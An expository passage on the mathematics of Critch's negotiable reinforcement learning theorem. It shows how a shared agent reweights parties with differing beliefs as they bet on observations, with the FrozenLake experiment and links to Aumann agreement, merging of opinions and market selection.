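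Perhaps this is too strict, since few people have exact forecasts. The economist Truman Bewley modelled a person who has a set of plausible probabilities and finds one plan at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under all of them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues that a group of such people can satisfy the usual Pareto condition and give everyone positive weight as long as at least one probability is plausible to all of them. If Alice puts the chance of red between 40% and 70%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 50%, the group can use anything from 40% to 50%. If Alice's range starts at 60% instead, the group has to give one of them zero weight.

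This possibility is fragile. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) let people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others, instead of sorting them into plausible and implausible. The group can then count everyone only if they all share a most plausible probability. If Alice's single best guess for red is 50% and Bob's is 51%, the group must ignore one of them, even if they rate every other probability almost the same. Nakamura notes a similar result in earlier work on markets, where traders with a related kind of preference can reach an efficient allocation without betting only if they share a most plausible probability.

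Kurata and Nakamura found a different difficulty, which comes from the earlier principle that if nobody finds plan X at least as good as plan Y, the group shouldn't either. In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives one of them 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives the other −70 in A and 30 in B. Both think the probability of A could be anything from 20% to 80%.

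At 80%, the reform is worth 10 to the politician who gains in state A, and at 20% it is worth 10 to the other. So neither politician can say that the status quo is at least as good, and under the principle the group can't say so either. Yet the politicians' utilities from the reform add up to −40 in both states, so a group that weights them equally should keep the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura proved that under this principle, a group can respect everyone's tastes only if all the members share one exact probability, not just the same range of probabilities.

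A group can also run into contradictions by letting people decide matters that affect only themselves. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) gives an example, restated here with concert seats and the weather. Alice assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to sun, cloud and rain, while Bob assigns 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

| Weather | Good seats under plan F | Good seats under plan G |
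|---|---|---|
| Sun | Both | Neither |
| Cloud | Alice | Bob |
| Rain | Neither | Both |

Alice thinks her chance of a good seat is 75% under F and 25% under G, while Bob's is 50% under either plan. She concludes that the choice affects only her and that the group should choose F. Bob thinks his own chance is 25% under F and 75% under G, while Alice's is 50% under either plan. He concludes that the choice affects only him and that the group should choose G, so the group can't defer to both of them.

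In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, subagents' beliefs double as their desires. A theorem shows that when there are only two possible outcomes, no pooled belief can benefit one of two disagreeing subagents without harming the other. A subagent benefits only if the pooled belief gives its favoured outcome a higher probability than the subagent does. If two subagents give the same outcome 90% and 60%, a pooled belief of 75% benefits the less confident one and harms the other. If they give it 90% and 20%, a pooled belief of 55% harms both.

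### Whether the disagreement should survive discussion

All of this would matter less if reasonable parties always agreed after talking to each other. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two parties must assign the same probability to an event if they have a common prior and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge. A common prior means that they started from the same probabilities before they learned anything. Common knowledge means that both parties know the current probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

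The proof works by averaging. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives red a probability of 90% and Bob gives it 10%. In every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, Alice's private information leads her to 90%, so the shared prior's average probability of red across those situations is 90%. The same calculation with Bob's information gives 10%. But both results are the shared prior's probability of red across the same set of situations, so they can't differ.

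An urn that Mongin used for a related purpose shows how people can come to agree. Suppose one in ten balls in the urn is white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, then estimate the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew white says 10%, since the other person's ball is probably black, and someone who drew black says 90%. If Alice says 10% and Bob says 90%, each can infer that exactly one ball was white, so both change their answer to 0%. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make the general point that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

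Recent work suggests that small departures from Aumann's conditions don't leave much room for disagreement. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that people with a common prior can't disagree substantially even if they have only approximate common knowledge. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) replaces the common prior with several conditions, most importantly that two agents with the same information have the same probabilities. So the key question is whether Alice and Bob would agree if they had seen all the same evidence.

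Critch doubts that real people come close to meeting Aumann's conditions. In the interview with Filan, Critch said that where the theorem needs a score of 1 on some measure of agreement, people might reach 0.3, not 0.99. A person's prior, if they have one, dates from before they had met many other people and reflects their genes and culture. Filan replied that people can also revise their priors by reasoning, so two people from different cultures might still reach agreement by talking. Critch accepted that people do revise their priors, but said that someone who does this becomes a different Bayesian agent, a change that Aumann's theorem doesn't cover.

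Critch doubts common knowledge on the grounds that people rarely know exactly what they disagree about. Two people might argue about privacy from AI systems until they reach a testable question, such as whether losing privacy would leave people distressed. But one might count feeling a little sweaty as distress while the other doesn't. In Critch's experience, when a disagreement seems to persist, further talk always reveals some confusion or difference in information, and both people turn out to have been wrong about what they disagreed on.

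This second doubt also counts against applying Critch's own theorem, which needs common knowledge too. If the parties have it and still disagree, Aumann's theorem implies that their priors differ. Critch noted that it would be enough to make the weaker assumption that they have reached a persistent disagreement which the machine can't help them resolve. But if Alice knows that Bob's forecast rests on something he has seen and she hasn't, she shouldn't simply bet against him. She might do better to ask what he saw, and perhaps to accept a smaller weight in return for the answer.

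## The negotiable reinforcement learning theorem and its experiment

Alice and Bob's robot made one observation and then one decision. A robot that works for them for years will make thousands of both, and its actions may affect what it observes later. In 2017 Critch proved that the correction used for the bet on the cake also works for a sequence of decisions. At each step, the robot picks the action with the highest sum of the parties' expected utilities, weighted by their effective weights. Every Pareto-optimal policy behaves this way for some pair of initial weights.

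In its announcement *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, presented the theorem as a way to make a shared AI system more attractive than a race to build separate ones. In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell restated the theorem in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and ran a simulated agent that follows the rule.

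### Two models of one robot

Each party describes the robot's situation with a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process in which the robot can't see the state of the world directly. Instead, at each step it receives an observation that depends on the state, and then it chooses an action. Alice has to fill in four things:

- the states the world could be in, and how likely each one is at the start
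- the chance of each new state, given the old state and the robot's action
- the chance of each observation in each state
- her utility for every complete sequence of states

Bob has his own model, which must have the same possible actions, observations and number of steps as Alice's, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. The states can differ. For example, Alice might think the tint comes from the icing, while Bob thinks it comes from a fault in the robot's camera. Because their utility functions are defined on whole sequences, either can care about patterns over time, such as never going two days without cake.

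The robot remembers everything it has observed and done. It can also choose between two policies by tossing a coin before its first observation, and then follow the chosen policy permanently.

### The imaginary coin

The proof begins with the same geometry as Mara's Saturdays, except that each party's expected utility now comes from that party's own model. Alice and Bob disagree about the cake, but they agree about the odds of the robot's coin toss, so a random mixture of two policies still lies on the straight line between them. The attainable points are therefore convex, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

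w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some initial weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to one, neither of them negative. E₁[U₁] is Alice's expected utility according to Alice, and E₂[U₂] is Bob's according to Bob.

Conversely, if a policy maximises this sum, no other policy is better for both parties. Critch and Russell use a stricter definition of Pareto optimality, under which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If Bob's weight is zero, a policy that maximises the sum could fail that test, for the same reason that Mara might have ended up on the hard stool.

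The sum contains two sets of beliefs, so the usual single-agent planning methods don't apply to it directly. Critch got around this by imagining that someone tosses a biased coin before the robot starts and never shows the robot the result. With probability w₁ the coin lands on Alice's side, in which case the world works as Alice believes and the robot's score is her utility. With probability w₂ it lands on Bob's side, and his beliefs and utility apply instead.

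A policy's expected score in this imaginary world is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], the same sum as before. So a policy is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob if, for some bias of the coin, it is the best policy for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. That agent has one set of beliefs and one utility function. (In their formal definitions of this world, Critch and then Critch and Russell multiply by the coin's bias again at every observation. This must be a slip, because the chances of the different observations would no longer add up to one. The 2018 definition doesn't have the extra factor.)

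A single agent can plan by working backwards from the last step. By Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, the best plan must also be the best way to continue from any point the plan might reach. The robot can therefore pick the action with the highest expected score given its history so far, assuming it will also choose well later, and ignore what it would have done if things had gone differently. Critch notes that this also explains why it is a mistake to continue a project just because of what you have already spent on it.

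Let o be the robot's observations so far, a its past actions, h the two together, and x an action it is considering. The expected score of x is

P(Alice's side | h) · E₁[U₁ | h, x] + P(Bob's side | h) · E₂[U₂ | h, x]

The robot can work out the first of these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(Alice's side | h) = w₁P₁(o | a) / [w₁P₁(o | a) + w₂P₂(o | a)]

Here P₁(o | a) is the probability that Alice gave to the robot's observations, given its actions. The result is Alice's effective weight, and Bob's has the same form. Both have the same denominator, which doesn't depend on x, so we can drop it without changing which action scores highest. That leaves the theorem. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some initial weights, the robot always chooses an action x that maximises

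w₁P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | h, x] + w₂P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | h, x]

If the initial weights are equal and the cake is red, the effective weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so the robot now keeps to the bet and gives it all to Alice.

All three papers state the rule for every possible history, which is slightly too strong, because a policy can be Pareto optimal and still contain bad instructions for situations that the robot's own earlier choices rule out. If both parties assigned the observations zero probability, both terms are zero and the robot may do anything. If only Alice did, the robot works for Bob alone from then on.

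With more than two parties, the coin becomes a die with one side for each party. In the interview with Filan (2020), Critch said the theorem is easy linear algebra and that the only special thing about it was bothering to think about it.

### Which predictions count

A party gains weight only by predicting what the robot itself observes. Suppose Bob is right that the cake contains walnuts and Alice is wrong. If the robot can't detect walnuts, Bob gains no weight. The reasons behind a prediction don't matter, so a party who expected red because of a faulty camera gains as much as one who expected it because of the icing.

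The robot also judges what an action would do for each party using that party's own beliefs, updated on what the robot has observed. It never averages the parties' beliefs. Suppose Alice thinks a cake is fresh, Bob thinks it is stale, and the robot can't tell. The robot then treats a slice for Alice as fresh and a slice of the same cake for Bob as stale.

Nobody gains bargaining weight by predicting what the robot will do. Suppose the robot has to find the cake first. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the cake is in the kitchen and a 10% chance that it is in the pantry, while Bob thinks the chances are 40% and 50%. Under the agreed policy, the robot tosses a fair coin to decide where to look. It looks in the kitchen and finds the cake.

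Alice gave this history a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and Bob gave it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The 0.5 comes from the policy, which both know, so it cancels when their weights are compared. If their initial weights were equal, their effective weights are now 0.67 for Alice and 0.33 for Bob. If the robot had looked in the pantry and found the cake there, the weights would have been 0.17 for Alice and 0.83 for Bob. Alice's mistaken guess about one room can reduce her weight only if the robot looks in that room.

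Critch writes these probabilities as P(o | do(a)), in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. This is the probability of the observations o if the robot carried out the actions a no matter what. The robot therefore learns nothing about the coin from its choice of action, but that choice determines which predictions it tests.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁(o | a) and P₂(o | a) cancel, as they did for Mara's drives. The robot then maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ with fixed weights. Critch calls this Harsanyi's formula, but it concerns only the policy the robot carries out, as the geometric result does.

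Alice's and Bob's relative weights stay fixed if they always agree about what the robot will observe, even if they disagree about things it never detects, such as the walnuts.

### The weights as bets

Critch describes a robot with a Pareto-optimal policy as a device for settling bets. In one example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice can propose that the robot favour her if they appear and Bob if they don't, and both will expect to benefit. If they start with equal weights, the theorem gives Alice a weight of 0.82 if the Horsemen appear and Bob a weight of 0.89 if they don't. If Alice and Bob would both welcome another bet that the robot could settle, its policy isn't yet Pareto optimal.

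A bet can make a fact important to the robot even when neither party has any other use for it. Critch and Russell imagine Alice and Bob betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither Alice nor Bob would ever base an important decision on his birth year, but whoever settles the bet needs to know it.

The tint of the cake is a fact of this kind. With equal weights, a robot that can't see the tint splits the cake and scores 20, while one that can see it scores 27, so seeing the tint is worth 7. If either Alice or Bob alone had the robot, seeing the tint would be worth nothing, because that person would take the whole cake whatever its colour.

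*Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, an online post about coalitions that choose a joint policy for themselves, connects these bets to the Kelly criterion, a formula gamblers use to decide how much of their money to stake. The formula suits someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. The post points out that the weights move exactly as money would among people who all bet this way.

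In the cake example, the weights work like bets. Alice and Bob each divide a weight of 0.5 between the two colors according to their beliefs. Alice bets 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, and Bob does the reverse. If the cake turns out to be red, they share the total weight of 1 in proportion to what each bet on red. Alice's 0.45 is nine-tenths of the 0.5 bet on red, so she ends up with a weight of 0.9 and Bob with 0.1.

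The post called it strange that selfish parties would bet like this. A small shift in weight often changes nothing, but a slightly larger one switches the robot from one action to another. A selfish bettor should care a lot about these thresholds, but the Kelly formula doesn't account for them. The post concluded that the parties must be betting for the common good.

A reader replied that selfish parties would agree to the same terms, and the author accepted this. The cake example shows why. If half a cake were worth 26 instead of 20, both parties would still prefer the bet, which each values at 27. The robot would agree, because after seeing red it scores giving Alice the whole cake at 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it at 26. If half a cake were worth more than 27, say 28, both the parties and the robot would rather split the cake.

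Smaller stakes would break this match. Suppose the parties stake only half as much, so that a red cake moves the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. If half a cake is worth 24, the robot splits the cake, because giving Alice all of it now scores only 21. But both parties would have preferred the bet before the robot looked at the cake.

The weight Bob keeps after losing reflects how bad an outcome he was willing to risk in a case he thought unlikely, and he can't spend it like money. Critch told Filan that the theorem describes efficient policies and isn't a recommendation, partly because of doubts about whether such bets are fair.

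### The weights as moral learning

Critch also considers what happens if we treat the imaginary coin as real. After seeing a red cake, the robot gives a 90% probability to the coin having landed on Alice's side. In the imaginary world, this means both that the cake's tint works the way Alice thinks and that her utility function is the correct one to pursue, so the robot seems to have learned something about values by looking at a cake.

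Critch concedes that many people would call this a type error. The coin is a fiction that ties a claim about how the world is to a claim about what an agent ought to do, and neither Alice nor Bob believes the two are tied. But many people feel that moral questions have right answers, and that we can find them by observing the world. Critch suggests that if a person's mind works roughly like a Pareto-optimal merger, a shift in the weights might feel like finding the answer to a moral question. When Mara wakes up fresh, it might seem to her that work is what really matters, when her work drive has only won a bet about how she would sleep.

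This is only a suggestion. The effective weights are problematic as degrees of moral confidence because, like the weights of Mara's drives, they depend on the arbitrary scale of each party's utilities. If Bob multiplied his by 10 and the parties adjusted the initial weights to keep the same policy, then after a red cake the robot would be 99% sure that Alice's values are correct, even though it would see the same cake and do the same thing with it. The red tint favours Alice nine to one on either scale. So an observation can shift the robot's confidence by a factor that doesn't depend on the scale, but the confidence itself doesn't mean much.

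### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simple game from OpenAI's collection of test environments. An agent crosses a grid one square at a time, moving north, south, east or west, and earns a reward when it reaches a goal. In the slippery version, each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to a neighbouring square it wasn't aiming for.

Desai and colleagues put two kinds of goal on the grid. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes moves never fail. The second party wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the lake is slippery. The agent always observes which square it is on, so only the result of the imaginary coin flip is hidden from it. That result determines both whether the lake is slippery and which goal counts.

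Desai and colleagues planned the agent's moves with point-based value iteration. Working out the best action for every possible belief would take too long, so this method solves the problem for a sample of beliefs, here 331, and uses those solutions for the rest. The researchers then placed the agent in one world or the other and watched what it did.

In the first trial, moves never failed. The agent first headed for goal 2 in the top-right corner. The first party had given each successful move a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so each success was evidence against the second party. After eight successful moves, the likelihood ratio was 1/0.8⁸, or about 6 to 1 in favour of the first party. If the two parties had started with equal weights, the first would by then have had an effective weight of 0.86. At frame 9 the agent turned downwards and made for goal 1.

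In the second trial, the lake was slippery and the first move failed. The first party had given this no chance, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. That weight could never have recovered, because zero times any probability is zero. If the first party had allowed a 1% chance of failure, its weight relative to the other party's would have fallen by a factor of only 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

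Desai and colleagues also estimated how much further reward the losing party would expect at each point on the agent's two routes, since a party that expects nothing more from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each point, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in a world that worked as the losing party believed, then averaged that party's rewards.

In the first trial, the second party thought the agent had a high chance of reaching goal 2 until frame 9, when that estimate began to fall sharply. In the second trial, the first party lost hope at the first slip.

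The second party's optimism makes sense given its beliefs. It had put the chance of eight successful moves in a row at 17%, so the run was unlucky but not extraordinary, and it still expected the lake to be slippery. It put the chance of at least one slip in the next five moves at 67%, and a single slip would reduce the first party's weight to zero. A party can therefore lose most of its weight and still expect to win, as long as it never doubts its own model.

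### What the reviewers thought

NIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published its reviews, which were more favorable about the theorem than about the experiment. One reviewer found the work in some sense "conceptually genius". Two wanted the proof of the main theorem in the paper, not just in the supplement, and the published version includes it.

The reviewers mainly complained that the experiment was too small. One asked for more experiments in environments that the agent can't fully observe, since that is the theorem's setting. Another pointed out that the grid had very few states and that both parties' models assumed the agent could see where it was. The criticism is fair, because in a partially observable world the agent would have to track the weights and a separate estimate of the hidden state for each party, and FrozenLake didn't test whether it could. The theorem rests on its proof,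 and the two trials show only that an approximate planner can reproduce the behaviour it predicts.

A reviewer also objected to the name. In reinforcement learning, a program usually learns which actions work by trying them and receiving rewards. Here the agent has both parties' models from the start and calculates what to do. It learns only which model fits its observations better. The reviewer thought the work belonged to the study of sequential decisions under uncertainty and wasn't convinced by the reply, but did think "Bayesian", a word used in the reply, was a better description.

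The theorem also requires exact probabilities from each party, and two reviewers doubted that people could supply them. One of them also thought people might prefer a fair policy to a Pareto-optimal one. Critch had already listed learning the parties' beliefs and utilities as future work, along with whether the parties would report them honestly.

Critch's list also includes ties on flat stretches of the frontier, which the weights don't settle. Critch suggested removing them, with a small loss, by changing the utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves. The model also sharply separates the agent from its environment. This separation is hard to make if someone can copy or simulate the agent or, as Critch and Russell add, if the parties keep some active control over it after its creation.

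The theorem also doesn't account for parties who revise their beliefs just by thinking, which Critch described to Filan as a major shortcoming. If Bob realises, without any new evidence, that he had no good reason to expect a green cake, the robot will still adjust his bargaining weight according to his original forecast.

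## How fast the weights move and where they stop

On the frozen lake, eight successful moves turn equal weights into a ratio of about 6 to 1. A simpler example shows how fast the weights move in general and when they stop. Every day, Alice and Bob's robot sees one toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Alice always gives heads a 70% chance, Bob always gives it 50%, and their initial weights are equal.

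### The log of the weight ratio

Each head multiplies the ratio of Alice's effective weight to Bob's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each tail multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Sums are easier to follow than products, so we take natural logarithms. A head then adds 0.336 to the log of the ratio, and a tail subtracts 0.511. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.72. After any number of tosses,

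log(Alice's weight / Bob's weight) = log(w₁/w₂) + the sum, over all tosses, of log(Alice's probability for the result / Bob's probability for it)

The average step is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or about 0.082 nats. Fifty tosses typically add 4.1 nats, which makes the ratio about 61 to 1. A hundred add 8.2 nats and make it about 3,700 to 1.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average log-likelihood that a forecaster loses per observation compared with the true probabilities. If the true chance of heads is p and the forecast is q, it equals

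KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero if the forecast is right and positive otherwise. The average step in the log ratio is Bob's divergence minus Alice's. Alice's is zero here, so the whole 0.082 comes from Bob's error.

Luck matters a lot at first. If 35 of the first 50 tosses are heads, the ratio is 61 to 1, but with 32 heads it is only 5 to 1, and with 38 it is nearly 780 to 1. Bob has about an 8% chance of being ahead after 50 tosses and a 2% chance after 100. In the long run the average steps outweigh luck, because their total grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

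The initial weights only add a constant to the log of the weight ratio. If Bob had negotiated an initial weight of 0.9, Alice would start 2.2 nats behind and would typically catch up in 27 tosses, which is less than a month.

The size of the disagreement matters much more. For small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error, so a forecaster who is half as wrong loses weight about a quarter as fast. If Bob said 69% instead of 50%, the ratio would take about 17,500 tosses, or 48 years, to reach 61 to 1. Mara's drives disagreed far more. The rest drive forecast a 30% chance that she would wake up fresh, but she did about 80% of the time, so it lost 0.53 nats per Saturday.

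### When every forecast is wrong

The weights can move even when neither forecast is right. Suppose Alice puts the chance of heads at 60% and Bob puts it at 90%, while the coin still lands heads 70% of the time. Alice loses 0.022 nats per toss and Bob loses 0.154. The gap is 0.132, so Alice's weight grows relative to Bob's faster than it did when her forecast was perfect. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture on economic modelling, derives the same formula for traders and concludes that markets select the less wrong model.

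"Less wrong" means having a lower divergence, which can differ between forecasts that miss by the same number of percentage points. When the chance of heads is 70%, forecasts of 50% and 90% both miss by 20 points, but the 90% forecast loses almost twice as much per toss because it gives tails only a 10% chance and tails comes up three times in ten. A subagent who said 50% would therefore lose to Alice, who said 60%, but beat Bob, who said 90%, so whether a subagent keeps its weight depends on which others it merged with.

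The winner may also be less accurate than the group was at the start. If Alice's initial weight is two-thirds and Bob's is one-third, the weighted average of their forecasts on the first toss is 70%, which is the true probability. After 50 tosses Alice typically has nearly all the weight, and the average is 60%. Selection can't make a group more accurate than its best member, although averaging can. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley made the general point about markets in *The Market Organism* (2006).

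If two agents' forecasts are equally accurate, neither permanently takes all the weight. Suppose the coin is fair, Alice says 60% and Bob says 40%. Each toss is equally likely to move the log ratio up or down by 0.41, so its average change is zero, but the weights still don't stay near equality. QuantEcon simulated a tie between two traders with equal initial weights. One of them had more than 95% of the total in 43% of the runs at period 10, 79% at period 100 and 96% at period 2,000. The lead keeps switching between the traders forever, with long spells in which one has almost everything.

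### When the subagents learn

So far Alice and Bob have not updated their beliefs about the coin, even after seeing it land heads 70 times in 100 tosses. Now suppose both know that the chance of heads is either 70% or 50%. At the start, Alice thinks it is 70% with probability 0.7, and Bob thinks so with probability 0.3. Each updates this probability by Bayes' rule after every toss.

After a few hundred tosses, both are practically certain that the chance is 70%. Their forecasts then agree, so further tosses don't change the ratio of their weights. The ratio stops at 7 to 3, leaving Bob with 30% of the weight permanently, because almost all the probability each of them assigned to a long history comes from the true hypothesis, which Alice initially gave 0.7 and Bob 0.3. QuantEcon found the same limits for two learning traders, whose shares reached them within 40 periods in the simulations.

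A coin could have any bias, so a more realistic learner spreads belief over the whole range from 0 to 1. Alice might start with a uniform prior, which treats every bias as equally likely, and Bob with a Beta(10,10) prior, a bell-shaped curve centred on 50%. After k heads in n tosses, Alice's forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if she had already seen one head and one tail. Bob's is (k + 10)/(n + 20), as if he had already seen ten of each. Their forecasts are 69.6% and 66.7% after 70 heads in 100 tosses, and 70.0% and 69.6% after 700 heads in 1,000.

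QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* shows that if two such learners start with equal weights, the ratio of their weights settles at the ratio of their prior densities at the true bias. Alice's density is 1 everywhere. Bob's density at the true bias of 0.7 is 0.7⁹ × 0.3⁹ divided by 0.00000108, which is about 0.73. The divisor makes the total area under his curve equal to 1. The ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's therefore settles near 1 to 0.73, and Bob keeps about 42% of the weight.

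| Tosses so far (70% heads) | Alice to Bob, fixed forecasts of 70% and 50% | Alice to Bob, learners with uniform and Beta(10,10) priors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 1 to 1.38 |
| 50 | 61 to 1 | 1 to 1.02 |
| 100 | 3,700 to 1 | 1 to 0.90 |
| 1,000 | more than 10³⁵ to 1 | 1 to 0.75 |
| Long run | grows without limit | 1 to 0.73 |

Bob leads early because Alice's uniform prior wastes a lot of belief on extreme coins, such as one that nearly always lands tails. His final share depends on the coin. If the true chance of heads were 50%, he would end up with 78% of the weight, and if it were 90%, about 0.04%. So a learner who keeps some weight for good may keep very little. In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic who expects mostly tails and an optimist who expects mostly heads watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, and the ratio settles near 76 to 1 in the optimist's favour.

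### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this kind of agreement is common. Suppose Alice and Bob see the same observations forever, and Bob considers possible every event that Alice does, including events about the infinite future. Then Alice can be certain that their forecasts of the entire future will converge. If Alice also considers possible every event that Bob does, Bob can be certain of it too.

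The proof that QuantEcon presents links the subagents' disagreement directly to the weights. At any moment, the largest gap between Alice's and Bob's probabilities for any future event is exactly half the average size of the proportional change that Bob expects in the likelihood ratio between then and the end of time. So the weights can't settle while the subagents still disagree about what the robot will see.

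Fixed forecasts of 70% and 50% fail the condition. Alice is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be 70% and Bob is certain that it will be 50%, so each rules out what the other expects. More tosses don't help, because neither will change their forecast.

Bob can also lose all his weight when his forecasts get closer and closer to Alice's. Suppose Alice always gives heads the correct 70%, while Bob's forecast is too low by 20 points divided by the square root of the toss number. His losses get smaller, but their sum grows without limit, so his weight tends to zero. This happens very slowly, and after a million tosses the typical ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's would still be only about 4 to 1. If his error were instead 20 points divided by the toss number itself, the sum would be finite and he would keep a share. This is a case of a theorem Shizuo Kakutani published in 1948,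 which implies that when the forecasts are independent, Bob is either certain to lose all his weight in the limit or certain to keep some.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns what Alice and Bob can be sure of given their own beliefs. It doesn't cover the learners in the table, because a uniform prior gives zero probability to any exact bias, including 70%. For a coin with one fixed bias, we need the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. After many tosses, each learner's belief about the bias approaches the same narrow bell curve around the observed frequency, whatever smooth prior the learner started with, so their forecasts still merge.

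### The price of a needless parameter

Learners can also lose bargaining weight slowly. Suppose Alice estimates the chance of heads on a coin flip. Bob suspects that each flip depends on the previous one, so he separately estimates the chance of heads after a head and after a tail. Both have uniform priors. The flips are in fact independent, with a 70% chance of heads, so both of Bob's estimates converge on 70% and his forecasts end up as good as Alice's.

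A trader who has to learn the truth still loses all his weight in the end to one who knew it from the start. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron calculated the size of the learner's loss, and Blume and Easley (2011), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich*, use their result to compare traders who learn. After n observations the loss is about half the log of n for each parameter, plus a term that doesn't grow. Roughly, n coin tosses are enough to distinguish about √n values of a parameter, so a learner who spread belief over all of them gave the right one a prior probability of about 1/√n.

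Bob incurs this penalty twice and Alice incurs it once, so the ratio grows in proportion to √n. It is typically about 3 to 1 after 100 tosses, 32 to 1 after 10,000 and 320 to 1 after a million. Reaching 61 to 1 takes about 37,000 tosses, compared with 50 when Bob always said 50%. In practice, a merged agent might finish its work long before an unnecessary parameter reduced any subagent's weight much.

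The extra parameter is needless only if each toss is independent of the last. If heads came up 75% of the time after a head and 65% after a tail, Alice would never learn this and would keep losing about 0.005 nats per toss. Bob's extra loss grows only with the log of the number of tosses, so he would soon overtake her, and after a few thousand tosses Alice would have almost no weight. When subagents don't know how complicated the world is, a rich model seems safer, because the penalty for needless detail is much smaller than for leaving out something real.

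### What each subagent expects

In the earlier example with fixed forecasts of 70% and 50% and equal weights, a head raises Alice's weight to 0.583 and a tail lowers it to 0.375. Alice thinks heads has a 70% chance, so she expects her weight after the toss to be 0.7 × 0.583 + 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.521. Bob's weight will be 0.417 after a head and 0.625 after a tail. He thinks the two are equally likely, so he also expects a weight of 0.521.

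When subagents disagree about the next observation, each expects to gain weight. A subagent gains weight when it gave the result a higher probability than the weighted average of everyone's forecasts did, and it expects such results to come up more often than that average implies. Over 50 tosses, Alice expects a weight ratio of about 61 to 1 in her favour, and Bob expects about 78 to 1 in his.

The single agent from the proof of Critch's theorem has beliefs that are the weighted mixture of Alice's and Bob's. With equal weights, this agent gives heads a 60% chance and expects Alice's weight after the toss to be 0.6 × 0.583 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.5, its current value. The expected weight equals the current weight from any starting weights and over any number of tosses, which makes the weight a martingale. This is because the weights are the agent's probabilities for which side the imaginary coin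 landed on, and nobody can expect evidence to move their own probabilities in a particular direction.

Each subagent's weight can move even though its average stays constant. Under the mixture, Alice has a 50% chance of ending up with almost all the weight and a 50% chance of ending up with almost none, so her average weight is still 0.5.

Bob can also work out how unlikely a bad loss is. By his probabilities, a toss multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to his by an average of 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1. If a ratio starts at 1, never goes below zero and always has an average of 1, the chance that it ever reaches 61 is at most 1 in 61, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. So when the ratio reaches 61 to 1, Bob has seen something he gave less than a 2% chance.

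### Who survives in a market

Economists worked on the same mathematics well before anyone applied it to a shared robot. In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman suggested that competition drives out firms that behave irrationally. Later writers extended the idea to investors with poor forecasts, but decades passed before anyone checked whether it was true.

In an early result, Blume and Easley considered traders who all save the same fraction of their wealth. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome end up with all the wealth, but if nobody does this, the richest traders may not be the best forecasters. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions*, let traders choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately then drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're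 so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal allocation and found that only patience and beliefs determine which traders survive, meaning their consumption doesn't shrink to zero.

Because the 2006 result covers any efficient allocation, it doesn't matter whether the allocation came from a market or from a merger. Suppose the robot divides a fixed amount of flour between Alice and Bob every day. If the division is efficient, then after any history the robot can't raise the weighted sum by moving a spoonful from one to the other. So

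w₁P₁ × (Alice's marginal utility) = w₂P₂ × (Bob's marginal utility)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to the history, and marginal utility is the value of one more spoonful. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, derive this condition for traders and use it to settle who survives. As Alice's effective weight grows relative to Bob's, Bob's marginal utility has to grow relative to hers. Alice can't have more than all the flour, so her marginal utility can't fall to zero. Bob's must therefore rise without limit, and his share of the flour must go to zero.

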